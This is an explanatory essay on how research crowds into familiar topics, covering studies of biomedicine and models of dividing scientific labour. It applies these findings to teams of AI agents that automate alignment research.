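Human researchers also crowd into familiar topics, and language models learn about science from the resulting papers. Some of this crowding is herding, in which researchers choose a topic or method because others work on it or because it brings rewards. But they may also concentrate on a topic because they have good evidence that it matters. Most of the detailed measurements of this crowding come from biomedicine, where a program can track which chemicals, genes and proteins appear in millions of papers.

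### How often chemists try something new

*Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013) built a network from about 6.5 million biomedical abstracts. Each point in the network is a chemical, and a link joins two chemicals that appear in the same paper. Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of the links in new papers were already in the network. Another 12.4% joined two known chemicals for the first time, and 1.8% involved a chemical new to the literature.

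These shares hardly changed in 25 years, although the number of untried links between chemicals grew from 22 for every known link in 1983 to 188 in 2008. Most of those untried links are probably not worth an experiment, but Foster and colleagues argue that researchers were still missing many worthwhile ones.

The 85.8% figure makes chemists look more cautious than they are, because a paper that makes one new link may repeat several old ones. Counting whole papers gives a milder result, with more than 60% making no new link, according to PsyPost's *Pressure to ‘publish or perish’ may discourage innovative research, UCLA study suggests* (2015).

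Among published papers, new work earned more citations on average. Failed projects leave no paper, so Foster and colleagues could not measure how often projects fail. Instead, they calculated how often risky projects would have to succeed to earn as many citations on average as conservative ones. The last column of the table applies their calculation, assuming that 80% of conservative projects succeed.

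| What the project contributed | Average citations within three years | Success rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Only known links | 8.38 | 80% |
| A new link between known chemicals | 11.00 | 61% |
| A new chemical | 12.90 | 52% |

Foster and colleagues doubt that risky projects succeed this often. If they are right, a researcher who wants citations should stick to known links, even though the field would learn more from new ones. But this part of their argument rests on a guess about failure rates.

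Some researchers take the risk anyway. Winners of 137 scientific prizes introduced new chemicals more often than other researchers did, and winners of the most prestigious prizes also made more new links within established areas. The winners' papers came from the 30 years before each prize, so the security that comes with a prize cannot explain the difference. Foster and colleagues suggest that researchers who take the risk are gambling on a major discovery, but they leave open whether prizewinners take more risks, see further ahead or are just luckier.

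### Would bolder choices speed up discovery?

The same three researchers and Ian Foster then studied how much this caution slows discovery. Their paper, *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, trea​ts science as a series of experiments that gradually uncover a network of links between molecules. According to Ball's *Scientists are playing it too safe when choosing topics for investigation*, they rated a strategy by how many experiments it needed to find a given share of the links now known. Strategies could differ in, for example, how strongly they favoured the best-connected molecules.

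UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) describes a supercomputer test of thousands of research strategies. The efficient strategies became riskier as a field aged, with more attempts to link distant molecules. Scientists in real fields instead concentrated more and more on molecules that were already well studied.

Caution makes sense in a young field, where an experiment on an important molecule has a good chance of finding something new. Once researchers have found most of that molecule's links, another experiment on it will probably repeat an old result, which is why Rzhetsky and colleagues found the greatest waste in mature fields. They also found that publishing failed experiments would speed up discovery, because other researchers would not have to repeat them.

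This calculation rates strategies by how quickly they uncover links that people eventually found, so it cannot count discoveries that nobody has made yet. It also doesn't account for how valuable a link is. Ball points out that working out how a known drug acts can be very useful without adding any link to the network.

Two outside experts raised broader doubts in Inside Science's *Is Science Getting Less Risky?* (2015). Daniele Fanelli, who studies research practices, agreed with the recommendations but said the data could not show whether scientists chose conservative experiments because of funding policy or because it was rational on scientific grounds. The statistician John Ioannidis argued that stepwise progress is sometimes more important than disruptive innovation. He was also scathing about how the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asks reviewers to score proposals for innovation,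 because he thought very little truly innovative research could survive a panel of 30 well-established scientists.

Drug trials show a similar preference for familiar targets. *The Clinical Trials Puzzle* (2023) simulates how drug developers choose which proteins their drugs target. In the simulation, the current strategy, which favours proteins that earlier drugs have targeted, tested 1,121 proteins, while a strategy of picking new proteins at random tested 2,655. Random choice reduced the crowding but did not end it, since it still aimed 110 drugs at a single protein, compared with 175 under the current strategy. These figures don't measure how many drugs would work, and many randomly chosen proteins might be poor targets.

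### Genes and proteins that few people study

When scientists published the human genome, they gave biologists a list of thousands of genes and proteins that hardly anyone had studied. *The human genome and drug discovery after a decade* (Isserlin, Bader and colleagues, 2011) checked whether research had spread out as a result. One example was the kinases, a family of 518 human proteins that help control other proteins. Before a full list appeared in 2002, the 50 most popular kinases accounted for 84% of the literature on the family. Their share was 77% from 2003 to 2008 and 74% in 2009.

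The 300 kinases that were least popular in 2002 accounted for only 5% of the literature in 2009. On average, then, a kinase in the top 50 received about 90 times as much attention as one in the bottom 300. Measured by entropy, the literature was no more varied than if researchers had studied 142 of the 518 kinases equally and ignored the rest.

Research on other proteins follows the same pattern. More than 75% of research on human proteins still focused on the 10% that scientists had known before the genome was mapped. The figure comes from a related *Nature* article by several of the same scientists, as reported in BioWorld's *Risk-averse funding, lack of tools slow research progress*.

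*Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) extended the analysis to nearly all human genes that code for proteins. The 16% of genes that had appeared in a paper by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015, while 27% of genes had never been the main subject of a paper. Stoeger and colleagues estimated that, at the current pace, biologists would need at least another 50 years to study every gene properly.

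One neglected gene, C1orf106, has since turned out to matter. Genetic studies had given it the second-strongest link of any gene to ulcerative colitis, an inflammatory disease of the bowel. It also turned up unusually often in experiments that compare the activity of many genes at once. This evidence was available to everyone, but nobody followed it up for years. When researchers did study the gene, they found that it helps to regulate the junctions that hold neighbouring cells together in the linings of organs. Stoeger and colleagues chose this example because it worked out, and many other neglected genes may be less interesting.

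### Herding or good evidence?

Popular genes are more likely to be important, but not by enough to explain how much more attention they get. Stoeger and colleagues found that the most studied genes were three to five times as likely to show signs of importance, such as a link to a disease or a physical trait, yet they received 13 times as much attention as the least studied ones.

That gap alone does not prove that researchers are herding. If one gene is four times as likely as another to matter, every researcher with time for a single project might sensibly study the likelier gene, and the field would then learn nothing about the other.

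Better evidence is that Stoeger and colleagues could predict how much researchers had published on a gene from just 15 of its physical, chemical and biological properties, with a rank correlation of 0.61 between predicted and actual numbers. The properties included the gene's length and how much of its product cells make, which affect how easy a gene is to study with traditional methods. The correlation rose to 0.87 when they used a larger set of properties and added the number of papers on the matching genes in laboratory organisms. So biologists tended to study genes that were easy to work with, or that somebody had already studied in mice or flies.

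Scientists also seem to have chosen which nuclear receptors to study based on convenience. These receptors are proteins that respond to hormones and similar molecules. Scientists discovered about 30 of them at around the same time in the 1990s, and all looked promising as drug targets. Companies tried to make chemical tools, molecules that switch a receptor on or off, for all of them but succeeded with only some. By 2009, anyone could buy a good tool for each of the 19 most studied receptors in the family, but for only two of the other 29.

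Isserlin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate cause from correlation. But interest in a receptor tended to rise when a tool for studying it became available, and the papers that introduced these tools were among the most cited. Aled Edwards, a biochemist on the team, explains in The Scientist's *The protein bias* that funders pay for tools when a protein seems important, but scientists can hardly find out whether it is important without the tools.

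This kind of crowding isn't a response to good evidence, or exactly to career rewards, and AARs could be subject to it too. The agents in Anthropic's August trial worked only on failures that already had benchmarks, which alignment researchers rely on roughly as biologists rely on chemical tools.

Career rewards also matter. Isserlin and colleagues note that grant reviewers expect applicants to explain how their work fits with existing knowledge and to provide preliminary results, both of which are difficult for a protein nobody has studied. Special funding for bold research may not solve this. Stoeger and colleagues looked at NIH grants intended for exploratory or innovative work, including some that required no preliminary data, and found the same imbalance as in the rest of the literature, where 5% of genes account for half the publications.

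Researchers can even neglect a gene that their own experiment has highlighted. Experiments that measure thousands of genes at once often turn up understudied ones. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* reports that the focus then shifts to well-studied genes as researchers summarise and write up their results, and stays there in later studies. The August AARs lost options at a similar stage, when each wrote up only its top-ranked method.

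Strong evidence can draw researchers to neglected subjects, though. BRAF, PINK1 and LRRK2 were obscure kinases until genetic studies linked them to human diseases, and by 2009 all three had become popular subjects. In *On the Growth of Scientific Knowledge*, He and Zhang (2009) studied three decades of research on baker's yeast. They found that important subjects tended to attract attention earlier, but that researchers also preferred familiar subjects to new ones, which slowed innovation. The most popular subjects still changed much more often than chance would predict, so a field can be crowded at any one time and yet explore many subjects over 30 years.

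### Leading scientists and large fields

Leading scientists, like established topics, can keep a field narrow. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), the economists Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied what happened to areas of the life sciences after a leading scientist died unexpectedly early. The scientist's collaborators published less in the area, while people who had never worked with the scientist published more, and these outsiders' papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. The state of a field is unlikely to cause a scientist's early death, so this is stronger evidence of cause and effect than a simple correlation. It suggests that outsiders with good ideas had been staying out of these areas.

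A field does not necessarily spread into more directions as it grows. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans reported that when a field publishes very many papers each year, citations go disproportionately to papers that are already well cited, and new papers have little chance of joining the most cited ones. They suggest that scientists who face too many new papers fall back on the work that everyone knows.

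Agents can read far more than people, so they may not need that shortcut. But people still have to decide which of the agents' results to trust and build on. If a lab's agents produced thousands of alignment papers a year, human readers could be in the position Chu and Evans describe, even if the papers were varied.

### What has AI done to science so far?

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of this question. It covers 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The team trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI, from early machine learning to today's chatbots. The model identified 310,957 such papers, 0.75% of the total, and agreed well with human experts on a sample.

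Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as other scientists and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior researchers who used AI took an expected 7.3 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.7 years for those who did not. Successful people may have been more likely to take up AI, but the advantage in papers and citations remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers.

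To compare the range of topics, Hao and colleagues converted each paper into a vector. They drew many samples of papers that used AI and papers that did not, then measured the "diameter" of the space each sample covered. The median diameter was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of the 200 or so subfields. The papers that used AI were also less evenly spread across topics.

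Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues call such groups "lonely crowds", because many people build on one popular result without taking much notice of each other. Among all pairs of papers that cited the same source, the closest pairs that did not cite each other were much closer in subject than the closest pairs that did. This suggests that some teams duplicate one another's work without knowing it.

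Citations were also more unevenly distributed among the AI papers than among the others. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.754 for citations to AI papers and 0.690 for citations to the others.

### What the contraction means

Hao and colleagues write that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics science covers. Their study doesn't quite show this, because it compares AI papers with other papers rather than science before and after AI. Only one paper in 133 used AI, so even if every AI paper had been about the same topic, the rest of science could have remained as broad as ever. That would change if AI came to dominate research, and its share has grown quickly in all six disciplines.

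The 4.63% is also a difference in distance, so it does not mean that one topic in 20 has disappeared. Part of it could come from shared vocabulary. A program that compares titles and abstracts may place a paper about proteins closer to one about earthquakes if both describe training a neural network.

Hao and colleagues say they cannot fully establish that AI causes research to narrow. They found that scientists use AI disproportionately in areas with plenty of data. AI may be drawing scientists away from areas where data are scarce, which would narrow research. But scientists in data-rich areas may also have added AI to the work they were already doing, in which case the AI papers would cluster together without anyone having changed topic. Following the same scientists before and after they started using AI would help distinguish these explanations.

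However, an AI paper and the papers that cite it together covered 3.46% more ground than a non-AI paper and the papers that cite it. Individual AI papers did lead to further work, and the narrowness came from how tightly the AI papers clustered around the same starting points.

Most of these papers also used AI to analyse data, not to come up with ideas. Their results for the era of large language models agree with the earlier ones but are preliminary. Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues studied that era more directly in *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (*Science*, 2025). Using data from three large collections of preprints, they found that scientists who wrote with the help of language models produced more papers and drew on more diverse earlier literature. AI may therefore widen what scientists read while narrowing what they work on, since finding obscure papers does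 not necessarily lead scientists to work on obscure problems.

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned in a 2024 *Nature* article, *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, that relying too much on AI could create scientific monocultures, in which a few kinds of method, question and viewpoint crowd out the alternatives. A farm that grows a single crop can be very productive until a disease it cannot resist arrives, and a science with a single approach is similarly vulnerable to any error in that approach.

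Messeri and Crockett also worried that scientists would not notice, because researchers who use AI to test a vast number of hypotheses may believe they are exploring every possibility when they are exploring only the ones AI can test. They argue that this could happen but do not measure whether it does. In *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, Feng and Liu (2026) expect that research directed by people and carried out by agents will cover more ground and reveal hidden connections between fields, but they also list convergent thinking among its likely harms.

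### What would copies of one model lack?

Human science is a poor standard for automated research to aim for. People leave promising genes unstudied for decades, and some of their reasons might not apply to a team of agents. An agent has no job to lose if a project fails. It can also record its failures where every other agent will see them. Human scientists rarely do this, though Rzhetsky and colleagues found that it would speed up discovery. And when an agent's experiments are as short as those in the August trial, trying a bold idea that fails takes far less time than a biologist loses on a failed project.

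However, developers could easily recreate these pressures. The citation figures from Foster and colleagues suggest that researchers choose safe projects when they need reliable results. A model that learns from its average score on research tasks has much the same incentive. Si, Yang and colleagues trained a model this way, and it settled on simple ideas.

Another source of variety in human science is that scientists become attached to different problems, whether or not they are trying to be original. Isserlin and colleagues observe that protein scientists often build up expertise in one system and then keep studying it, and they quote the biochemist Arthur Kornberg as saying that "scientists love to fondle their problems". This narrows each scientist's work but can broaden the field, because someone who has spent 20 years on an unfashionable protein will not drop it when a more popular one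 comes along. Copies of one model all start with the same expertise. Unless somebody assigns them different directions, as Wen and colleagues did in April, no copy has more reason than the others to stay with an unfashionable problem.

Scientists also learn from different teachers, who disagree about which problems matter and which methods to trust. A language model is trained on the work of all these rival schools and can often argue for any of them when asked, but it lacks a group of colleagues who are each committed to a different one. The nearest equivalent would be several separately trained models, although models from different companies share many preferences.

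Science gets a third kind of variety from newcomers, who keep arriving while older scientists are still at work. In the study by Hao and colleagues, papers that used AI had an average of 1.99 junior scientists per team, compared with 2.89 on other papers. The gap in established scientists was much smaller, 3.58 compared with 4.01. If newcomers are more likely to bring in outside ideas, as the research on the deaths of leading scientists suggests, smaller teams could reduce a field's variety even when the remaining scientists are more productive.

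New models arrive more often than new generations of scientists, but a laboratory can replace every copy of its agents at once, so the old and new ways of thinking may never compete on the same problem. A human field usually contains both for decades, which slows the spread of good ideas but gives researchers time to show that unpopular ones work. The agents in the August trial had at most two days and little reason to keep working on an idea that had done badly at first.

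## When does a research field benefit from variety?

Unpopular methods sometimes work after a long trial, but often the same effort would have achieved more elsewhere. Since 1990, philosophers of science have used simple formulas and computer simulations to work out when a community should give such methods a long trial anyway. Critics have found hidden assumptions in much of this work and programming errors in one well-known simulation, so the results hold only under particular conditions.

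### Why some people should use the weaker method

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists trying to find the structure of a molecule. They can analyse X-ray photographs or build physical models by guesswork, and everyone agrees that X-rays are more likely to work. If each chemist picks the method more likely to work, they will all use X-rays, and nobody will find the structure if that method fails.

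Splitting the group helps because each extra worker on a method adds less than the one before. In one of Kitcher's formulas, the chance that method *i* succeeds with *n* workers is

*Pᵢ*(*n*) = *pᵢ*(1 − e^(−*kn*)),

where *pᵢ* is the chance of success with unlimited workers, and *k* measures how quickly the method approaches that limit as people join. Kitcher assumed for simplicity that the two methods cannot both succeed, so the community's chance of success is the sum of the two. With *N* workers in all, the best number to put on the better method is

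*n* = (*kN* + ln *p₁* − ln *p₂*) / 2*k*,

or everyone, if the formula gives more than *N*.

Suppose there are ten chemists, the limits are 60% for X-rays and 30% for guesswork, and *k* is 0.3. The formula gives 6.2, so about six chemists should use X-rays.

| Using X-rays | Using guesswork | Chance that the community succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 57% |
| 8 | 2 | 68% |
| 6 | 4 | 71% |
| 5 | 5 | 70% |
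| 0 | 10 | 29% |

The tenth chemist to use X-rays adds only one percentage point, while the first to use guesswork adds nearly eight. A smaller group has less reason to split between the two methods, and if there are three chemists or fewer, all of them should use X-rays.

Kitcher asks how a "philosopher-monarch" with complete control of the scientific workforce would assign people. A laboratory that runs AARs has almost that much control, and Wen and colleagues used it in April when they gave each agent a different direction. The monarch can also judge each theory's merits perfectly, which no laboratory can do. But a rough guess is enough in this example, because any split with five to seven chemists on X-rays gives a 70% or 71% chance of success.

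### Can rewards produce a good split?

Even without a monarch, ambition can produce some of the same variety. Suppose whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of being that person. When all ten chemists use X-rays, each has a 5.7% chance of the prize. One who switches to guesswork has a 7.8% chance. A second also gains by switching, but a third would not, so the group settles with eight using X-rays and two guessing. Its chance of success is then 68%, compared with 57% when all ten use X-rays and 71% with the best possible split. Kitcher argues that chemists who care only about the prize can serve the community better than chemists who each choose the method most likely to find the truth.

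*The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens, 2003) uses this kind of reasoning to explain why scientists give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, even if another team finishes only a week later. A second discovery of the same fact usually adds little for society, so effort on a weaker project is wasted whenever the stronger one also succeeds. Strevens argues that rewarding only the first success suits this situation because it draws some scientists to the weaker project but keeps more of them on the stronger one than rewarding each person's marginal contribution would.

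Both arguments assume that scientists know how many others are working on each project and how likely each project is to succeed. In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) simulated 500 scientists choosing between two projects with the same potential, one of which was harder because it needed more workers. The scientists earned rewards according to their marginal contributions. When they could see everyone's choices, they divided themselves well between the projects. When they could see fewer colleagues' choices, more of them chose the easier project, and eventually nobody worked on the harder one. In other runs, the scientists could see everyone's choices but disagreed about how hard the projects were, and up to 12% ended up on the wrong project.

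*Novelty versus Replicability* (2022) adds that the case for the priority rule depends on findings being replicable. If first results are often wrong, a second team's work is a useful check, but the priority rule discourages that work by giving it no credit.

AARs with a shared leaderboard can see what the others are trying, so they would avoid part of the first problem. But identical agents that decide at the same time would all choose the same method. In the prize example, the chemists switch one at a time, and each takes account of those who have already moved. If ten identical agents decided at once, they would all see that switching was to their advantage and switch, leaving nobody on the better method. To split between the methods, they would have to take turns, choose at random or receive assignments.

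### Can researchers share too much?

Researchers who try an unfamiliar method may still drop it too soon because of bad luck. Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), describes four medical researchers considering a new treatment. They put the probability that it beats the old one at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, so only the last two try it. The new treatment is better, but both experiments come out slightly against it, which happens 16% of the time in this example.

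If the four share their results, even the most optimistic of them now puts the probability at 0.46, and nobody tries the new treatment again. Doctors already know how well the old treatment works, so using it will never reveal that they were wrong about the new one. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only one of the two results, their estimate would have stayed at 0.56 and the experiments would have continued.

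Zollman simulated this as a two-armed bandit problem, named after the slot machine. The old treatment works 50% of the time. The new one works 50.1% of the time, but the researchers know only that its rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. In each round, every researcher gives 1,000 patients whichever treatment seems better, then uses Bayes' rule to update on all the results they can see. Groups whose members saw only their two neighbours' results settled on the better treatment more often than groups whose members saw everyone's, but they took much longer. Zollman also tried every possible network of six people. In four of the five most reliable ones, removing any single link would have cut the group in two.

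In a 2010 paper, Zollman found that stubbornness can help in the same way as limited sharing, because researchers with strong opinions keep testing a method after a few bad results. Disagreement is useful when it lasts long enough for a fair test and then ends, but stubborn researchers who also see little of one another's evidence may never agree.

Sharing less helps only on hard problems. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated Zollman's simulation with many other settings. Zollman had made the treatments extremely hard to tell apart. With 1,000 patients, chance typically moves the observed success rate by about 1.6 percentage points, 16 times the real difference between the treatments. When the new treatment worked 51% of the time, ten researchers who saw only their neighbours' results did better than ten who saw everyone's, but by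 less than two percentage points. At 52.5%, the advantage disappeared.

Large groups also gained little from sharing less, because they gathered so much evidence that they were rarely wrong. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, full sharing led to the right answer in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds on average. Sharing only with neighbours led to the right answer every time but took 1,977 rounds.

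Rosenstock and colleagues also point out that withholding evidence is an odd remedy when evidence is scarce. Researchers could instead agree to collect more data before dropping a method, or keep trying the option that looks worse. In a related simulation by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, agents did better with limited sharing when they tried the apparently worse option 5% of the time, but better with full sharing when they tried it 35% of the time.

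In Anthropic's trials, it is sometimes easy and sometimes hard to tell which method is better. In April, the best AAR methods beat the human baseline by so much that a little bad luck would not have hidden the difference. Two methods that score almost the same after half an hour of training are more like Zollman's treatments, and a team of only five agents might well abandon the better one. Repeating the runs before dropping either method would reduce that risk without hiding any agent's results from the others.

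### Followers and mavericks

Choosing between two known treatments is simpler than most research, where people do not know all the options in advance. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) represents a research topic as a grid of 10,201 squares. Each square is one approach, and its height represents how important that approach's findings would be. The grid is mostly flat, with two hills. Simulated scientists start on the flat part and learn a square's height by visiting it.

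Weisberg and Muldoon compared three kinds of scientist. "Controls" ignore everyone else and try to climb. "Followers" prefer squares that others have already visited, while "mavericks" avoid them. Groups of ten mavericks found both peaks 99% of the time and averaged 80 steps. Groups of ten controls found both 95% of the time but averaged 6,075 steps, and groups of ten followers never found both. Mavericks also seemed to help followers explore, since adding ten mavericks to 400 followers raised the explored share of the hills from 17% to 28%, more than the mavericks could account for by themselves.

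Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found errors in two of the program's three strategies. On flat ground, for example, the controls should have been walking but stood still 98% of the time. Scientists who wandered at random until they reached a hill, and then climbed it, found both peaks in an average of 249 steps. Compared with these wanderers, the mavericks' advantage falls from a factor of about 76 to about three, although the comparison slightly favors the wanderers because they could see which way was up.

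Alexander and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent benefit of variety came from these errors. They also tested more rugged landscapes with many dimensions and found that learning from others helped only in certain cases. So whether a community should divide its work depends on the shape of the landscape, which researchers may be unable to know.

The simulation was never a strong argument for mixing the two types, since groups made up entirely of mavericks did best. Weisberg and Muldoon favoured a mixture only because they assumed that mavericks need more resources, as scientists who avoid others' work cannot borrow their techniques and equipment. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, attributes the simulation's weak support for a mixture to implausible design choices, and offers another version in which a mixture of explorers and followers helps. The benefit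 appears only if scientists can change topic fairly easily and know something about work unlike their own, and it grows as they become more flexible and better informed.

Zollman's researchers, by contrast, did better with less information, because they see noisy results that can mislead them about which treatment is better. In the landscape simulations, a visit always reveals the true height, so knowing about others' work mainly helps scientists avoid repeating it. A team of AARs could share what each agent is working on straight away, but treat early scores with caution until someone has replicated them.

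AARs should meet Thoma's conditions more easily than people do, because they can read everything their colleagues write and aren't tied to a specialty by decades of work in it. But copies of a model may all be followers, or all be mavericks who set off in the same direction.

### Does a varied team beat a team of the best?

The best-known argument for variety comes from the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page. *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004) describes a simulation in which agents searched for the highest number on a large ring of random numbers. Each agent could check only three fixed distances ahead and moved whenever it found a higher number. In a team, each agent started where the last one got stuck. Teams of randomly picked agents did slightly better on average than teams of the best individual agents,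 because the best agents tended to check similar distances and so got stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem along these lines, which people have since cited in support of diversity in companies and universities. *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), by the mathematician Abigail Thompson, argues that the proof contained mistakes and that the corrected theorem is trivial. The theorem assumes that whenever one agent gets stuck short of the best answer, some other agent can make progress. It also draws its teams from a pool so large that it contains many copies of the best agent. The "best" team therefore consists entirely of copies of that agent and gets stuck wherever one copy would, while in a large enough random team, whenever one member gets stuck, another can make progress. Thompson argues that the theorem assumes its own conclusion and has nothing to do with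 real groups of people.

The objection is a good one for human teams, whose best members are not clones, but laboratories do run AARs as teams of copies of the best agent. However, the theorem applies only if someone on the mixed team can make progress whenever the others are stuck, and other companies' models may not be able to do this if they favour similar ideas. Copies of a language model are also less rigid than the agents in the theorem, because the same model can give different answers to the same question.

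### Why similar attempts are worth less

A short calculation shows how much similarity costs when a laboratory generates many ideas and uses only the best. Suppose the quality of ideas follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the quality of any two ideas has correlation *r*. If *r* is at least 0, the quality of idea *i* can take the form

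*Xᵢ* = √*r* · *Z* + √(1 − *r*) · *Eᵢ*,

where *Z* is a part that all the ideas share, such as an assumption they all depend on, and *Eᵢ* is a part unique to each. All these parts are independent, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The shared part raises or lowers every idea equally, so it has no effect on which one is best. Only the unique parts differ. If *mₙ* is the expected value of the highest of *n* independent draws from the bell curve, the expected gain of the best idea over the average one is

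√(1 − *r*) · *mₙ*.

For 100 independent ideas, *mₙ* is 2.51. If the ideas have a correlation of 0.8, the expected gain falls to √0.2 × 2.51, or 1.12 standard deviations. This is between the expected gains from four independent ideas (1.03) and five (1.16).

| Number of ideas | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.12 | 0.56 |
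| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.45 | 0.72 |

Generating more ideas always helps, but the benefit grows slowly. In Leike's example, the best of a million ideas with a correlation of 0.8 between them would be about as good as the best of 40 independent ideas.

Spreading ideas over method families helps much more, because the laboratory no longer relies on one shared assumption. Suppose each family has its own shared part, so that ideas have a correlation of 0.8 within a family and none between families. If all the families are equally good on average, 100 ideas split evenly between two families give a gain of about 1.5, and the same number split evenly among ten families gives about 2.1.

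Variety may also lower average quality, because agents have to try approaches they consider weaker. With 100 ideas, reducing the correlation from 0.8 to 0.5 adds 0.65 standard deviations to the expected gain from picking the best one, so the added variety is worthwhile if it lowers the average idea's quality by less than that.

The correlation here is between the ideas' performance, not their descriptions, so it isn't directly related to the 0.8 threshold that Si and colleagues used to detect duplicates. Two nearly identical proposals can perform very differently if one contains a bug, and two that look unrelated can fail for the same reason. Nobody has measured this correlation for alignment ideas, so we can't use the table to predict how much variety would help a real team.

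### When to spread out and when to converge

The gain from variety depends on how well a judge can recognise the best idea. If the judge's scores correlate at *s* with the unique part of each idea's quality, the expected gain shrinks further, to *s*√(1 − *r*) · *mₙ*. A judge who picks the better of two ideas 60% of the time has an *s* of about 0.31, and one who does so 77% of the time has an *s* of about 0.75. *TASTE* reports these rates for Claude Fable 5 and people respectively, but it measured how often they agreed with experts, who can be wrong.

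| 100 ideas | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge right 60% of the time | 0.35 | 0.78 |
| Judge right 77% of the time | 0.84 | 1.88 |

When a field has similar ideas and a poor judge of them, improving the judge helps about as much as making the ideas completely independent. Doing both is best, because each makes the other more valuable. This matters most for fuzzy tasks, where researchers can't find the best idea by running a benchmark.

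Variety has no such advantage when every attempt counts equally. If a laboratory used all 100 ideas and cared about their average result, the correlation would not change the expected average. It would only make the outcome less certain, though that could be serious if the methods were safeguards meant to back one another up.

The case for converging is strong when one method is plainly better. In Kitcher's example, if guesswork had less than about a 4% chance of succeeding even with unlimited workers, all ten chemists should use X-rays. A team of agents needs evidence that its favourite method is that far ahead. Clear, fast feedback can provide this with little effort, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the search by Si, Yang and colleagues. The sycophancy team in August had less evidence of its own because it had hardly tried anything else.

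Splitting researchers among methods can also leave every group too small to succeed. Kitcher considered methods that achieve little until enough people join. Suppose X-rays have a 60% chance of success and guesswork a 30% chance when all ten chemists work on them, and half that with five chemists. An even split then gives a 45% chance of success, compared with 60% if everyone uses X-rays. Alignment experiments that take half an hour on one chip do not have this problem, but a method that needs a large training run might. A laboratory with only enough computing power for one such run cannot usefully divide that power among ten methods.

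Urgency also favours converging. Kitcher compared backing the likelier of two rival theories at once with giving both a fair trial. Suppose that backing the true theory immediately gains 100 points and backing the false one loses 100. A trial has a 50% chance of settling the question, but because it takes longer, success is worth only 40 points. Failure is worth nothing, so the trial is worth 20 points on average. If the theories have probabilities of 55% and 45%, backing the likelier one immediately is worth only 10 points on average, so the trial is better. At 80% and 20%, backing the likelier one immediately is worth 60 points, which is more than the trial.

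A developer that must decide soon how to align its next model may therefore be right to put most of its agents on the favourite method, even if a field with more time would spread them out. But this calculation assumes the 80% figure is right. If the agents all got that figure from the same papers, their agreement is weak evidence for it, and a few small tests of the alternatives would be more useful than the calculation suggests.

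## Does a wider search give better results?

Several teams have varied or measured how widely AI agents search, then checked how well the agents did. Their results disagree, and Anthropic's two trials of automated alignment researchers (AARs) had opposite results.

### Nine directions or none

In the April trial on weak-to-strong supervision, the team whose nine agents each had a different vague direction recovered 0.97 of the performance gap. The team without directions improved more slowly and made much less progress, but Anthropic reports that it reached almost three times the human baseline of 0.23, which is a little below 0.7.

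That is a large difference, but with only one team of each kind, nobody knows how far apart two identical teams would have finished. The directions may also have helped as hints, not just by adding variety, because people who knew the field wrote them. For example, one direction was to use interpretability tools, and a method that read the student model's internal activity later scored 0.93. Giving all nine agents the same good hint would have helped to separate the effect of hints from the effect of variety.

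Vague directions also worked better than detailed ones. While developing the trial, Wen and colleagues found that agents did much worse when they carried out specific ideas from the pool that Claude had written in advance. This was partly because the pool was skewed, but also because many ideas that sounded principled did not work in practice. Agents committed to those ideas wasted computing time on them, when they would otherwise have switched to something else after the first bad results.

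Wen and colleagues also considered a more mechanical way to keep the search wide: an evolutionary algorithm that favours neglected directions even when their scores are low. Such an algorithm uses only the final score of each idea. If training fails because of one bad setting, it may abandon the whole direction, whereas an agent can read the training log, correct the setting and try again. They concluded that agents should choose their own next steps. They drew these lessons from development runs and did not confirm them at full scale.

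### Thirty human ideas

The August trial gave less support to a wide search. Chen and colleagues gave each of 30 new teams one human idea to start from, and compared them with 30 teams that chose their own direction. Both groups worked on the same seven alignment failures. The first group had instructions to implement the human idea faithfully, then improve it, and to drop it only if something else clearly worked better after a fair try. The two groups performed about equally well.

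This tested whether an experienced researcher's starting point beats the agents' own. It didn't really test variety, because all five agents in a team received the same idea. The human ideas may not have been very different from what the agents would have tried anyway. Judges rated how surprising each method was from 1 to 100. For sycophancy, they gave the human idea 36 and the agents' best method 39. For power seeking, the scores were 41 and 42 respectively.

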